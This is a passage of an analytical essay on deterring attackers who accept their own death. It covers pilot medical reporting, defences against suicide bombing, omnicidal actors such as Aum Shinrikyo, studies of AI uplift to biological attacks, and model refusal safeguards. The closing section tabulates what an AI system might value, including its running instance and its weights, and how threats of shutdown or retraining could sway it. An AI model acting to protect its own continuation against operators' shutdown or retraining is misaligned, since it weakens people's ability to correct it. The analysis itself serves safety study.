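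The threat of losing his licence thus seems to have discouraged the co-pilot from reporting honestly. In Shavell's model of careless owners, a penalty works better when good behaviour removes it, but under the rules for pilots an honest report could bring the penalty on. Such a report might have ended the co-pilot's career, while silence carried no penalty as long as nobody found out.

His case also suggests that indifference to survival need not be permanent. In December he was worried about insuring his future income, so he presumably still expected to have a future. Whether or not he did, an employer has more influence over a troubled employee while he still has something to lose, and can use that influence to help him come forward.

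The BEA therefore tried to make reporting less risky for pilots. It recommended that airlines reduce the financial loss to pilots who lose their licence on medical grounds, that EASA define conditions under which pilots may fly while taking antidepressants, and that airlines set up peer support groups where pilots and their families can raise problems. Since 2002, an Australian programme has let pilots with well-managed depression keep flying under medical supervision.

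The other approach was to rely less on the pilot's own word. The BEA recommended clear rules requiring doctors to inform the authorities when a patient's health is very likely to endanger the public. Canada already requires doctors to report a pilot whose condition is likely to make flying hazardous, and protects them from legal action if they do so in good faith. German rules did not make clear when public safety outweighed a patient's privacy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Should pilots have to go through tougher medical screenings?* quotes the BEA's director as saying German and French doctors are "very attached to this notion of medical secrecy".

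One objection to compulsory reporting is that pilots who expect their doctors to report them may stop seeing doctors. The BEA took this seriously and said that authorities had to address pilots' fear of losing their livelihood at the same time. If authorities required reporting without addressing that fear, they might learn less than before.

The experts whom the BEA consulted thought that testing every pilot in depth for serious mental illness would be neither productive nor cost-effective. Illnesses such as acute psychosis are rare and hard to predict. Suppose that one pilot in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a test detects 90% of dangerous pilots but wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. Testing all 100,000 would flag about 1,000 healthy pilots and might still miss the dangerous one. The BEA recommended closer follow-up only for pilots with a known history of psychological trouble, a much smaller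 group that would have included the co-pilot.

### Planning for attackers who will die

Regulators of nuclear sites, by contrast, assume that attackers may be willing to die. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, sets a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a site's defences must be able to stop. They include trained and dedicated people who are willing to kill or be killed, as well as insiders. To meet this standard, a site needs barriers, alarms and guards that would stop attackers with the stated numbers, weapons and skills, not just deter them. The aim is to guarantee protection whatever the attackers' motives, though nobody can prove that guards will succeed.

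A break-in at another American nuclear site shows how far practice can fall short. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) describes how three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, got into the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in July 2012. Y-12 stores uranium and belongs to the Department of Energy, whose own security rules apply there. The intruders set off an alarm, but guards ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Officers inside the storage building heard hammering on the wall and took it for maintenance work.

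The protesters wanted only to splash blood on the building as a symbol of evil. They did not appear to want to die, but the prospect of arrest had not deterred them, so the site's protection depended on the guards' response. Dillon and colleagues point out that the alarms had worked as designed. Engineers can test an alarm to estimate how often it will fail, but they can much less easily estimate how often a tired guard will assume a noise is harmless. The same difficulty limits explosives screening at airports, where nearly every alarm is also false.

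### Which rules are still worth having

Bag matching is useless against a suicide bomber, but it does not help him, so an airline can keep it alongside other measures and lose only what it costs. Cooperating with hijackers does help one who intends to crash the plane. A reinforced cockpit door protects passengers from an intruder but endangers them if the pilot is the attacker. The case for the door therefore depends on which danger is greater, and on how much a second person in the cockpit or better medical care for pilots reduces the danger from the pilot.

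Bag matching stops only attackers who want to live, but they are probably the larger group, which is a reason to keep it. Suppose that, of ten people who would put a bomb in a checked bag, eight are unwilling to die and two are willing, and that explosives screening finds nine bombs in ten. With screening alone, an average of one bomb gets through. If bag matching first deters the eight, the average falls to 0.2. Bag matching fails when the attacker accepts death, and screening fails when a detector or its operator misses the bomb, so each can stop attacks that the other would not.

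The figures are invented, and they don't account for the chance that some of the eight would attack something else instead. Better screening also makes bag matching less useful. Perfect detectors would make it unnecessary, as INFORMS noted in 2001. But no detector is perfect, and matching every bag was never very expensive.

Bag matching also makes an attack harder for groups that do have people willing to die. A group that can send a bomb in an unaccompanied suitcase risks only the bomb. If the bag has to travel with a passenger, the group must give up one of its members or trick an outsider into carrying it. The burden depends on how easily the group can find people to send.

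## Suicide bombing campaigns and the organisations behind them

A guard at the target meets only the suicide bomber, who by then has little left to fear. Police who act earlier can also go after the people who recruited him, made the bomb and arranged to get him near the target.

### Detectors in the street

Kaplan and Kress (2005), in *Operational effectiveness of suicide-bomber-detector schemes*, asked what a city would gain from sensors that could detect a bomber on foot. No sensor was then cheap and reliable enough to deploy widely, so they imagined a perfect one that was hidden, detected every bomber who came within ten metres, and never raised a false alarm. If such sensors did not save many people, real ones would not either.

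The bomber in their model arrives at a random point, either in a grid of streets lined with shops or in a large open plaza, and walks for about a minute on average before reaching a crowd. The sensors' benefit is the chance of detecting him at least ten seconds before the explosion, multiplied by the number of casualties people can avoid in the time left. With a hundred people around the target and no warning, the model gives an average of 28.5 casualties. For comparison, the 85 suicide bombings in Israel between 2001 and 2003 each killed 5.5 people and wounded 40 on average.

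The table shows how many casualties the perfect sensors prevent in each attack. In the last two rows the bomb is much larger and would otherwise cause 37.3 casualties.

| What people do after the alarm | Sensor coverage | Prevented, street grid | Prevented, plaza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone drops to the ground | Full | 19.7 | 16.9 |
| Everyone drops to the ground | Half | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Half the crowd escapes | Full | 7.3 | 6.3 |
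| Half the crowd escapes | Half | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The best of these results cuts casualties by more than two-thirds, but it requires a sensor at every intersection and a crowd that reacts correctly within seconds. Detecting 80 per cent of bombers in time would take about 150 sensors in a plaza 500 metres square. People in a crowd also partly shield one another, so in some cases running away or lying down would increase the number hurt. Most of the casualties prevented would be injuries, because the Israeli bombings wounded about seven people for each one they killed.

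A late warning leaves little time to act on it. American fighters off Okinawa likewise did better when they intercepted a raid farther out.

Kaplan and Kress also doubted that sensors would deter bombers, who had often attacked openly defended targets. Those attacks show that visible defences do not deter every bomber, but not how many bombers they do deter. Kaplan and Kress expected sensors to be useful at known targets with controlled entrances, such as airports and government buildings. For attacks on random shops and restaurants, they recommended spending on intelligence instead. They noted that Israel had stopped the great majority of planned suicide attacks by arresting would-be bombers or destroying bomb-making laboratories.

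### Arrests and targeted killings

Israel's experience during the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000, is the most closely studied case. *Preventing Suicide Attacks by Terrorists* (Martin, 2023) treats it as an example of successful prevention. The yearly figures below come from *The Shape of Things to Come* (Jaeger and Paserman, 2009), which uses the records of B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation.

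| Period | Suicide attacks that killed an Israeli | Other suicide attacks | Israelis killed in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, from 29 September | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2001 | 11 | 14 | 79 |
| 2002 | 32 | 26 | 215 |
| 2003 | 16 | 6 | 137 |
| 2004 to 15 January 2005 | 8 | 8 | 54 |

Throughout these years, Israel arrested suspects and killed selected militants. In *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel* (2005), Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two tactics. They found that attacks increased until March 2002 and then declined steeply until the end of 2003. In their "terror stock" model, the rate of bombing depends on the number of people available to plan and carry out attacks. An arrest or a killing removes someone from this stock, but it may also provoke others to join. According to Jaeger and Paserman's summary, the results suggested that killings enlarged the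 stock and arrests reduced it.

Kaplan, Mintz and Mishal (2006) reached a similar result by another method in *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel*. They fitted monthly data from 2001 to 2003 to models in which each operation raises or lowers the rate of attacks and the effect then fades. Arrests appeared to lower the rate, while bombings seemed to increase after targeted killings. They also found limited evidence that Israel intercepted a larger share of bombers on their way to a target when it expected more attacks. If so, the number of successful bombings may have a ceiling. For example, ten attempts with half intercepted and twenty attempts with three-quarters intercepted both result in five successful bombings.

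The record covers only 36 months, and Israel did not choose its tactics at random. If it killed militants when it feared an attack, bombings might have increased afterwards even if the killings had no effect. Arrests also became much easier after Israeli troops re-entered Palestinian cities in the spring of 2002, so military control may explain part of the apparent effect of arrests.

Jaeger and Paserman used weekly data up to April 2004 and found that fewer Israelis died in the week after a targeted killing. The fall was largest for attacks by people from the district where the killing took place. This suggests that Israel had disrupted a local group, since greater vigilance would have reduced attacks from every district. But when they counted failed suicide attacks as well as fatal ones, the number of attacks rose as Israel went from no targeted killings a month to one or two, and fell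 only when it carried out more.

These findings are compatible, since a targeted killing may leave a group less able to carry out attacks for a while but more determined to try. According to Kirchofer in *Targeted Killings and Compellence*, however, Hafez and Hatfield (2006) concluded in *Do Targeted Assassinations Work* that the killings neither raised nor lowered violence.

The evidence for arrests is more consistent, though it comes largely from one group of researchers and one conflict. A prisoner can also give information about other people, an advantage that these models do not measure. An analysis paper from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, therefore advises governments to choose arrests partly for the intelligence they will bring.

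### The West Bank barrier

In 2002 Israel began building a barrier between itself and the West Bank to keep bombers out. In *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*, Perry, Apel and colleagues studied attacks and deaths between 1999 and 2011. Israel built different sections at different times, so the researchers could compare the timing and location of attacks with the progress of construction. They concluded that the barrier and accompanying security activities had prevented suicide bombings and other attacks, with little sign that attackers had moved elsewhere.

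In the study, the barrier's effect is hard to separate from that of the patrols and checkpoints around it. The timing also limits how much of the decline in suicide attacks can be attributed to the barrier. Attacks started to fall in the spring of 2002, when Israel had built little or none of it, and there were well under half as many in 2003 as in 2002. Arrests, military operations, a ceasefire in 2003 and political changes on the Palestinian side may all have contributed.

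The barrier could work without frightening anyone, because it physically stopped some bombers and made each attempt harder for the group to organise. Kamikaze pilots could avoid strong pickets by attacking weaker ones, but someone leaving the West Bank for an Israeli city had fewer ways round a nearly continuous line. This may explain why attacks did not shift elsewhere.

How far these results apply elsewhere is uncertain. *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* is a 2025 research plan to map the evidence on protecting crowded places and the gaps in it.

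### Are the organisers rational?

Arrests and barriers work even if they deter no one. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that states can also deter the organisations that send bombers. They answer three objections: that terrorists are irrational, that they care too much about their cause to fear punishment, and that states cannot find them to punish them.

One reply to the charge of irrationality relies partly on the work of Robert Pape, who studied suicide attacks around the world from 1980 to 2003. He argued that groups use them mainly to make democracies give up territory they occupy. He doubted that either military offensives or concessions would end such campaigns, and favoured preventive measures such as barriers.

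Scott Ashworth and colleagues objected in 2008 that Pape had studied only cases in which suicide attacks occurred. Suppose all twenty suicide campaigns in a study were directed against an occupier. Occupation would look like an important cause if none of a hundred conflicts without suicide attacks involved one, but if all hundred did, it could not explain why some groups turned to suicide attacks and others did not. A researcher who examines only the twenty campaigns cannot tell which is true. Pape published a reply the same year.

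The same problem affects the claim that suicide attacks are effective. Testing whether they win more concessions than other tactics requires comparing them with campaigns that used those tactics. Trager and Zagorcheva's argument needs only the weaker claim that organisers respond to expected gains and losses, which could be true even if they overestimate what bombing achieves.

Organisers may also want something other than territory. Jaeger and Paserman describe two rival accounts. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter argued that Hamas, a Palestinian Islamist movement, timed attacks to derail peace talks. Mia Bloom argued that Palestinian factions used attacks to compete for public support. These aims are also rational, but they make punishment riskier. A group that hopes to discredit moderates may welcome a violent reprisal, and threatening one would then encourage the group to attack.

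### Finding something to threaten

Trager and Zagorcheva reject the objection that terrorists are too highly motivated to be deterred. They reply that the bomber on his way to the target is the hardest person to deter. A state can act earlier and look for people who care less about the cause. The September 11 attacks took about five years of recruiting, fund-raising, travel and flight training, and each stage involved choices that a threat might have influenced.

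A weaker threat can deter a plot's supporters at an early stage, because the attack may never happen. Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 10, and the plot has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. His support then has an expected value of 1, so a 20 per cent risk of losing something worth 5 is enough to deter him. If the plot had an 80 per cent chance of success, the potential loss would have to be 40 at the same level of risk. But early preparations are often the hardest to detect.

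Financiers have property that a state can seize, and governments that sponsor terrorism have territory and armed forces that it can attack. Trager and Zagorcheva expect powerful states to deter sponsors from supporting very large attacks, because the retaliation would probably be proportionate. They are less confident about small attacks, for which a sponsor may expect only a mild response. Pursuing a financier after an attack can be worthwhile even if it takes more resources than his arrest alone would justify, because it makes other financiers take the threat seriously.

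To deter the most committed members, the state can instead threaten their cause. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon to stop attacks by Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that had used suicide bombers in the 1980s. About 400,000 people fled north, and 102 civilians died in a United Nations compound. Hezbollah did not give up, but it later agreed to stop attacking targets inside Israel, while Israel and its local allies agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held. Israel and Hezbollah went to war a few months after their article was published, which shows that such limits can fail even after lasting for years.

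Kirchofer argues similarly that a sustained campaign of targeted killings can threaten to leave a group without leaders and so endanger its cause, which gives the survivors a reason to stop. Jaeger and Paserman found that intended attacks fell when killings became more frequent. This is consistent with Kirchofer's argument, but equally consistent with the group having lost the people it needed to carry out attacks.

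The third objection is that terrorists have no "return address". Trager and Zagorcheva answer that many groups have known bases, and a state can damage a group's prospects without finding its members. It can help the government the group is fighting, support the group's rivals, or restrict the group's travel and fund-raising. If members care intensely about their cause, even a modest setback to it may matter to them.

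A state facing several groups may lack the resources to punish them all. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that the state promise to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous, to give each a reason to be less violent than the others.

They do not think this works against everyone. If a group wants exactly what the state most wants to prevent, the state has nothing to offer in return for restraint. Such a group might stop attacking under threat, but only to prepare a larger attack. For the United States, they put only parts of al-Qaeda in this category.

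In *Global Counterterrorism*, Alexandre Wilner notes a further difficulty. The United States had vowed to destroy al-Qaeda, so the group's leaders had little reason to believe that the Americans would stop hunting them if they stopped their attacks.

### A test in the Philippines

Trager and Zagorcheva's main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for greater autonomy for Muslims in the southern Philippines. The army overran the MILF's main base in 2000, but the MILF kept fighting. It had let foreign militants train in its camps and cooperated with al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah, the South-East Asian group that bombed Bali in 2002.

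After September 2001 the United States and the Philippines pressed the MILF to cut these ties. The Americans threatened to put the MILF on their list of foreign terrorist organisations, which would have restricted its fund-raising abroad, and to withhold $30 million in aid from the areas where it operated. The Philippine government was also negotiating over some of the group's political demands, so the MILF had something to gain by complying.

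In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about a hundred suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence and practical help against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that funded itself largely by kidnapping for ransom.

In the first half of 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in an operation against Abu Sayyaf. They killed several hundred of its members, but most of the leaders survived and the group moved to another island. The troops rescued one of the group's three hostages, and the other two died.

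The comparison is suggestive, but the groups differed in more than how the governments treated them. The MILF was larger and had political demands that a government could partly meet, whereas Abu Sayyaf mainly wanted money. Peace talks with the MILF had also begun before 2001. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that they can only speculate about what advanced those talks, but they are more confident that American pressure changed the MILF's dealings with other militants. However, the public warnings they quote date from 2003, after the MILF had promised to help.

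The case is evidence that a state can discourage a committed armed group from helping more dangerous ones. It did not involve a suicide bombing campaign, so it doesn't show that a state can persuade a group to stop sending its own bombers.

### Why the bomber does not defect

A suicide bomber and the people helping him have many opportunities to back out or sell the plan to the police. In *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (2008), Eli Berman and David Laitin asked why some groups have so few of these defections. They began with the fact that several of the deadliest groups also ran schools, clinics and charities in places where the government provided little.

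A member who betrays the group loses this help. If the police offer 50 for information, he gains by talking when belonging is worth 30 to him, but not when it is worth 80. Informing on a plot against an important target would bring a larger reward, so only a group with very dependent members can safely attempt one. A bomber's relatives may still need the group's clinic after he dies.

Such groups also demand sacrifices, such as years of religious study or strict rules of conduct. People with good prospects elsewhere stay away because they would have to give up too much, so the remaining members are those with the most to lose by leaving. In Berman and Laitin's account, the sacrifices therefore protect the group from informers even if they have no military purpose.

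Among the groups Berman and Laitin compared, religious organisations that provided services were deadlier than others and more inclined to use suicide attacks. Few such organisations exist, and the popularity and donations that services bring could explain part of the pattern. If Berman and Laitin are right, however, a government can weaken these groups by providing better services itself and by improving the prospects of people who leave. Members would then lose less by defecting, and neither measure threatens anyone's life.

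Wilner considers deterrence by denial as well as by punishment, and asks whether better defences have deterred terrorists or only redirected them. After September 2001, airport security made it nearly impossible to bring box cutters on board. A man then tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe, and in 2006 plotters planned to use liquid explosives. Each defence seems to have influenced how terrorists attacked aircraft, but not whether they did.

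In *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011), Wilner added a kind of deterrence he called delegitimisation, which challenges the religious or moral beliefs that make an attack seem justified. An organisation that promises its recruits martyrdom loses some of its appeal if clerics they respect call the attack murder. Delegitimisation lowers the value of a successful attack to the bomber and to the community whose approval the group wants, whereas the other kinds of deterrence threaten the bomber or make his bomb less likely to reach the target.

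### Punishing families and communities

Israel has demolished the family homes of suicide bombers partly because someone who is indifferent to his own survival may still care what happens to his parents. But demolition punishes relatives for something they did not do and may not have known about, and that objection would stand even if demolitions were proven to prevent attacks. International law prohibits collective punishment in occupied territory.

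Trager and Zagorcheva mention the option of threatening terrorists' families and communities, but do not pursue it because it may well increase support for the terrorists. The evidence on this is mixed. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, a study of house demolitions during the Second Intifada, compared places and periods, accounting for curfews and targeted killings. It found fewer suicide attacks in the month after Israel demolished the homes of bombers and their organisers, but more suicide attacks when Israel demolished houses because of their location.

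The difference makes sense if deterrence depends on sparing people who don't attack. A man who expects the army to destroy his family's house only if he attacks can protect it by staying home. If the army may destroy it anyway, staying home no longer protects the house, and he has a new grievance.

A month is also too short to show how demolitions affect recruitment. Dugan and Chenoweth's *Moving Beyond Deterrence* examined a wider range of Israeli actions towards Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. Repressive actions either had no relation to later terrorism or preceded an increase, while conciliatory ones generally preceded a decrease. These results cover many kinds of action and attack, so they do not contradict the finding about bombers' homes. Governments may also become more repressive when they expect more violence, which would make repression look worse than it is. Still, the results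 give little support to the idea that treating a whole population more harshly reduces terrorism.

Measures aimed at individuals can also harm others. In the B'Tselem records that Jaeger and Paserman used, 92 of the 241 people who died in targeted killings up to April 2004 were not the targets. The West Bank barrier also restricts the movement of Palestinians who have attacked nobody, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice advised that building it inside occupied territory was unlawful. Arrests are easier to direct at the right person and to reverse if the police make a mistake.

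### The number of attacks

Trager and Zagorcheva report that Pape's data contain 41 suicide attacks in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 from 2000 to 2003. The average rose from about four a year to ten, and then to more than forty. The worldwide annual total peaked in the mid-2010s, when Islamic State was at its strongest, and has since fallen.

The decline came much earlier in Israel. Suicide attacks killed 215 Israelis in 2002, but only 23 in 2005 (counting from mid-January), 13 in 2006 and 3 in 2007. Those three were half of all Israelis who died in the conflict in 2007, so other kinds of attack had not replaced the suicide bombings.

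## Mass-casualty weapons in the hands of people who accept their own death

A group that sends a suicide bomber usually expects to outlive him, but some weapons could kill the group too. A contagious disease may spread back to the people who released it, and a large nuclear war could destroy the country that started it. Anyone who wants to survive, or wants his people to survive, has a reason not to use such weapons even if nobody threatens to punish him.

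An attacker who accepts his own death may still hold back from using a weapon that would kill everyone, because he wants other people to survive. Torres (2016) points out in *Agential Risks* that someone who set out to cause human extinction would have to be willing to die and also want everyone else to die. This rules out most states and political terrorists, and even the kamikaze pilots, who died for a country they wanted to survive. The restraint is weaker when a weapon would kill many people but not everyone, because the attacker may expect his own side to be spared.

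### People whom no penalty would deter

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that in a large population, hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity would lead a few people to do so. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

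Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He considers deterrence inadequate for a sufficiently destructive weapon, even if the police were certain to catch every attacker.

The expected number of attempts is the number of people able to make one, multiplied by the share who are willing. Suppose 20 people in every million would attack if there were no penalty, and severe punishment would deter all but one of them.

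| People able to attack | Expected attempts, no penalty | Expected attempts, severe penalty | Chance of at least one attempt despite the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2,000 | 100 | Almost certain |
| 1 million | 20 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1% |

If a million people are able to attack, punishment cuts the expected number of attempts from 20 to 1. Harsher or more certain punishment cannot reduce it further, because the remaining attacker does not respond to punishment. Restricting the means of attack to 10,000 people reduces the expected number to 0.01.

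Whether one attempt is tolerable depends on the weapon. Bostrom supposes that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, and thinks most cities might well escape destruction in that case. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

One in a million is Bostrom's judgement, and nobody has measured the share. If it were one in a billion, a million people with the necessary skills would make 0.001 attempts on average. The calculation also assumes that skilled people are as likely as anyone else to be willing to attack. They may be less likely, since they have careers to lose, or more likely, if people who want to attack seek out the training.

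Needing accomplices also reduces the number of attempts. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) considers it almost certain that at least a few of the world's 8 billion people would want to exterminate humanity. But it argues that a group is far more capable than an individual, and that its members would usually all have to share the aim. If one person in a million is willing, a random group of five will practically never contain only willing people. Such a group therefore needs an ideology to bring its members together, and few ideologies call for everyone's death.

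Persuasion could in principle reduce the number of people willing to attack, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed is between 1 and 10,000, and is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If there are 10,000 willing attackers, devastation is certain. Reducing them to 5,000 prevents it only if more than 5,000 are needed, and the chance of that is about 7.5 per cent.

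Halving the number of people able to attack would help no more than this. Limits on access are more promising because they can reduce that number much further, for example from millions of people to the staff of a few laboratories. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that customers would not own the machines that make it. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess the suitability of staff with access to them, and federal agencies also vet those staff. He notes that other countries may have laxer rules, and that these controls focus on biological materials although information and technology are increasingly the main concern.

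Limiting access does not work if the ingredients are already widely available. In that case, Bostrom sees no general protection except surveillance close enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an attack. He leaves open whether such surveillance would be desirable overall. It would also flag many harmless people, as testing every pilot for mental illness would.

### Who would want everyone dead

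Torres lists five kinds of agent that might deliberately destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects: superintelligent AI, individuals with idiosyncratic motives, ecological terrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. States generally want to survive, so they are on the list mainly because they might impose a permanent tyranny.

*Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises two papers from 2018 in which Torres revised the list. The categories of people became apocalyptic believers, ecological extremists, idiosyncratic individuals and people with certain moral views, such as the belief that preventing all suffering would justify ending all life. The examples include the Gaia Liberation Front, whose stated mission is to extinguish humanity, and one of the Columbine school killers, who wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind.

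Attackers with the same motive can seek different levels of destruction, so Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, also classifies them by goal: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, triggering an apocalyptic war or causing extinction. Some attackers whose goals fall short of extinction want to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe RISE, a radical environmental group that planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own followers. Such a group has reason to avoid any weapon that would make the planet uninhabitable.

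In 2016, Torres looked for a notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's, and found none. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves but nobody else. Some individuals do combine the two wishes on a smaller scale, as the Germanwings crash showed. Torres thinks the Columbine killers would have pressed a button that destroyed the world, but this is a guess, since they never had that choice.

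Violent language is also an unreliable guide to intent. According to *Who shapes global risk*, terrorism researchers have found that groups such as Islamic State talk more or less about the apocalypse as their fortunes change, partly to recruit and keep members.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) studied the programme with the help of former insiders, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on their research.

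Aum grew out of a yoga studio founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert. Later he taught that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election.

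Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religion who interviewed Aum members after their arrest, reached a different conclusion about their aims. *Who shapes global risk* reports his finding that they expected outside powers to start a nuclear war and hoped to hold power in Japan afterwards. On either account, the members expected to live through the catastrophe, and their belief that they would be protected removed the same restraint that accepting death would have.

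The cult still feared the police. Bleek reports that it avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because investigators could have traced a purchase after an attack. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land deal, the cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992.

Aum had millions of dollars to spend on weapons, and its senior members included a doctor and a scientist with postgraduate training. Even so, its repeated biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. Bleek blames careless work and, above all, a lack of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people gain by doing a task and cannot easily learn from instructions.

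After these failures, Asahara came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their efforts. The cult turned increasingly to chemical weapons, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. Bleek concludes that a failed attack may be a warning of a more successful one, and that the lack of consequences for its early crimes had emboldened the cult.

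### What three decades of failure can show

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists' ambition to destroy humanity has "vastly outweighed" their capability. They consider success extremely unlikely, at least in the near to medium term.

*Who shapes global risk* describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson in which a biological attack requires success at a series of steps, and people with few resources may fail at any of them. If there are ten steps, a well-equipped institution with a 90 per cent chance of success at each will complete all of them about 35 per cent of the time. An amateur with a 30 per cent chance at each will complete them about once in 170,000 tries. In the model, the few powerful actors pose more of the risk, even though there are many more amateurs.

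The historical record is much weaker support for optimism, because a long run without a catastrophe is compatible with a considerable risk. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 2 per cent a year, thirty years without one would still be more likely than not. Even at 9.5 per cent a year, there would be a one in twenty chance of thirty years without one.

There are also very few cases to learn from. Bleek counts Aum's programme and the 2001 anthrax letters as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that failed attempts may be a biased sample, since successful attackers might differ from those who failed. The record comes from a period when very few people had the necessary skills, so it cannot show how many would attack if those skills became common.

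### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

AI models could make more people capable of mass-casualty attacks by giving novices the expert help that Aum lacked. Hong and colleagues tested such help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 participants. The two groups had similarly little laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale.

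According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to work with viruses, though novices with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it could have missed a moderate one. If 10 per cent of novices could complete the tasks unaided and AI doubled this to 20 per cent, a trial with about 76 people in each group would fail to find a statistically significant difference more often than not.

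AI made a clearer difference to work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or about three and a half times the original level. The study reports the improvement as 4.16 times, which seems to be a ratio of odds. AI made no clear difference on one test, which required long written answers about virology.

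Help with only some of the steps can still matter. If AI raised the amateur's chance of success from three in ten to five in ten at five of the ten steps, he would be about 13 times as likely to complete all ten, though his chance would still be about one in 13,000. If it did so at all ten steps, he would be about 165 times as likely to succeed, with a chance of roughly one in 1,000.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The models have also improved since the trial. The review cites later work in which frontier models gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory procedure, but this does not show that a novice could carry it out.

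Before releasing its model Beam, the AI developer Reflection ran a small trial to estimate marginal risk, the danger that Beam would add to what was already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how novices tried to plan a biological attack on paper with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection cautions that the results are not statistically significant and cover only one pathogen. Its laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, are at an early stage.

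Assessing marginal risk makes sense for a single release, but small increases can accumulate. If each of ten successive models gave an attacker 10 per cent more help than the one before, the last would give about 2.6 times as much as the original. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one would see only small changes.

### Safeguards that withhold help

Developers train models to refuse dangerous biological requests, and *BioTIER* (2026) is a benchmark of how well they do this. A refusal denies an attacker the model's help. He may give up if he concludes that he cannot succeed without it, and if he tries anyway, he has to manage without it. Neither effect depends on his fearing death or prison. Closing his account or reporting him to the police deters him only if he minds the consequences, although a report may also let the police stop him in time.

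A model's refusals are not a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker's motive. Asking again takes almost no effort, so a model that refuses nearly every dangerous request may still help a persistent person unless the developer also watches for repeated attempts. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them or control how other people's copies respond.

Refusals also affect legitimate users. If only one person in a million is willing to attack, nearly everyone who asks a sensitive question about a virus has a good reason to. A developer can refuse fewer legitimate requests by giving fuller access to researchers whose identity and workplace it has checked, much as laboratories vet the staff who handle pathogens.

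Other protections work after someone has released a disease. Bostrom recommends favouring research on outbreak monitoring, public health and air filtration. These reduce deaths whatever the attacker wanted, and they also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents.

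## Which threats and offers could influence an AI system

The operators of an AI model can stop a running instance, delete the weights or retrain the model to behave differently. Whether the prospect of these actions influences the model depends on what it values. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* treats an AI system as preferring one outcome to another if it would reliably choose the first. Threats and offers require only preferences in this sense, so they could influence a system that has no feelings.

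### What an AI might have to lose

The table lists five things that an AI might value and what could influence its choice in each case.

| What the AI values | Threats that could change its choice | When a high chance of failure deters it | What operators could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its running instance | Stopping that instance | If failing would get the instance stopped | More running time |
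| Its weights | Deletion or retraining | If failing would lead to either | A promise to keep the weights unchanged |
| The success of its goal, whoever pursues it | Any of the three, unless another system would pursue the goal as well | If failing would set the goal back | Resources for the goal |
| Its score on the present task | Stopping it before it finishes | If behaving well would score higher | A better score for good behaviour |
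| Being shut down | None of the three, though it might mind being kept running | If failing would delay shutdown | Shutdown in return for good work |

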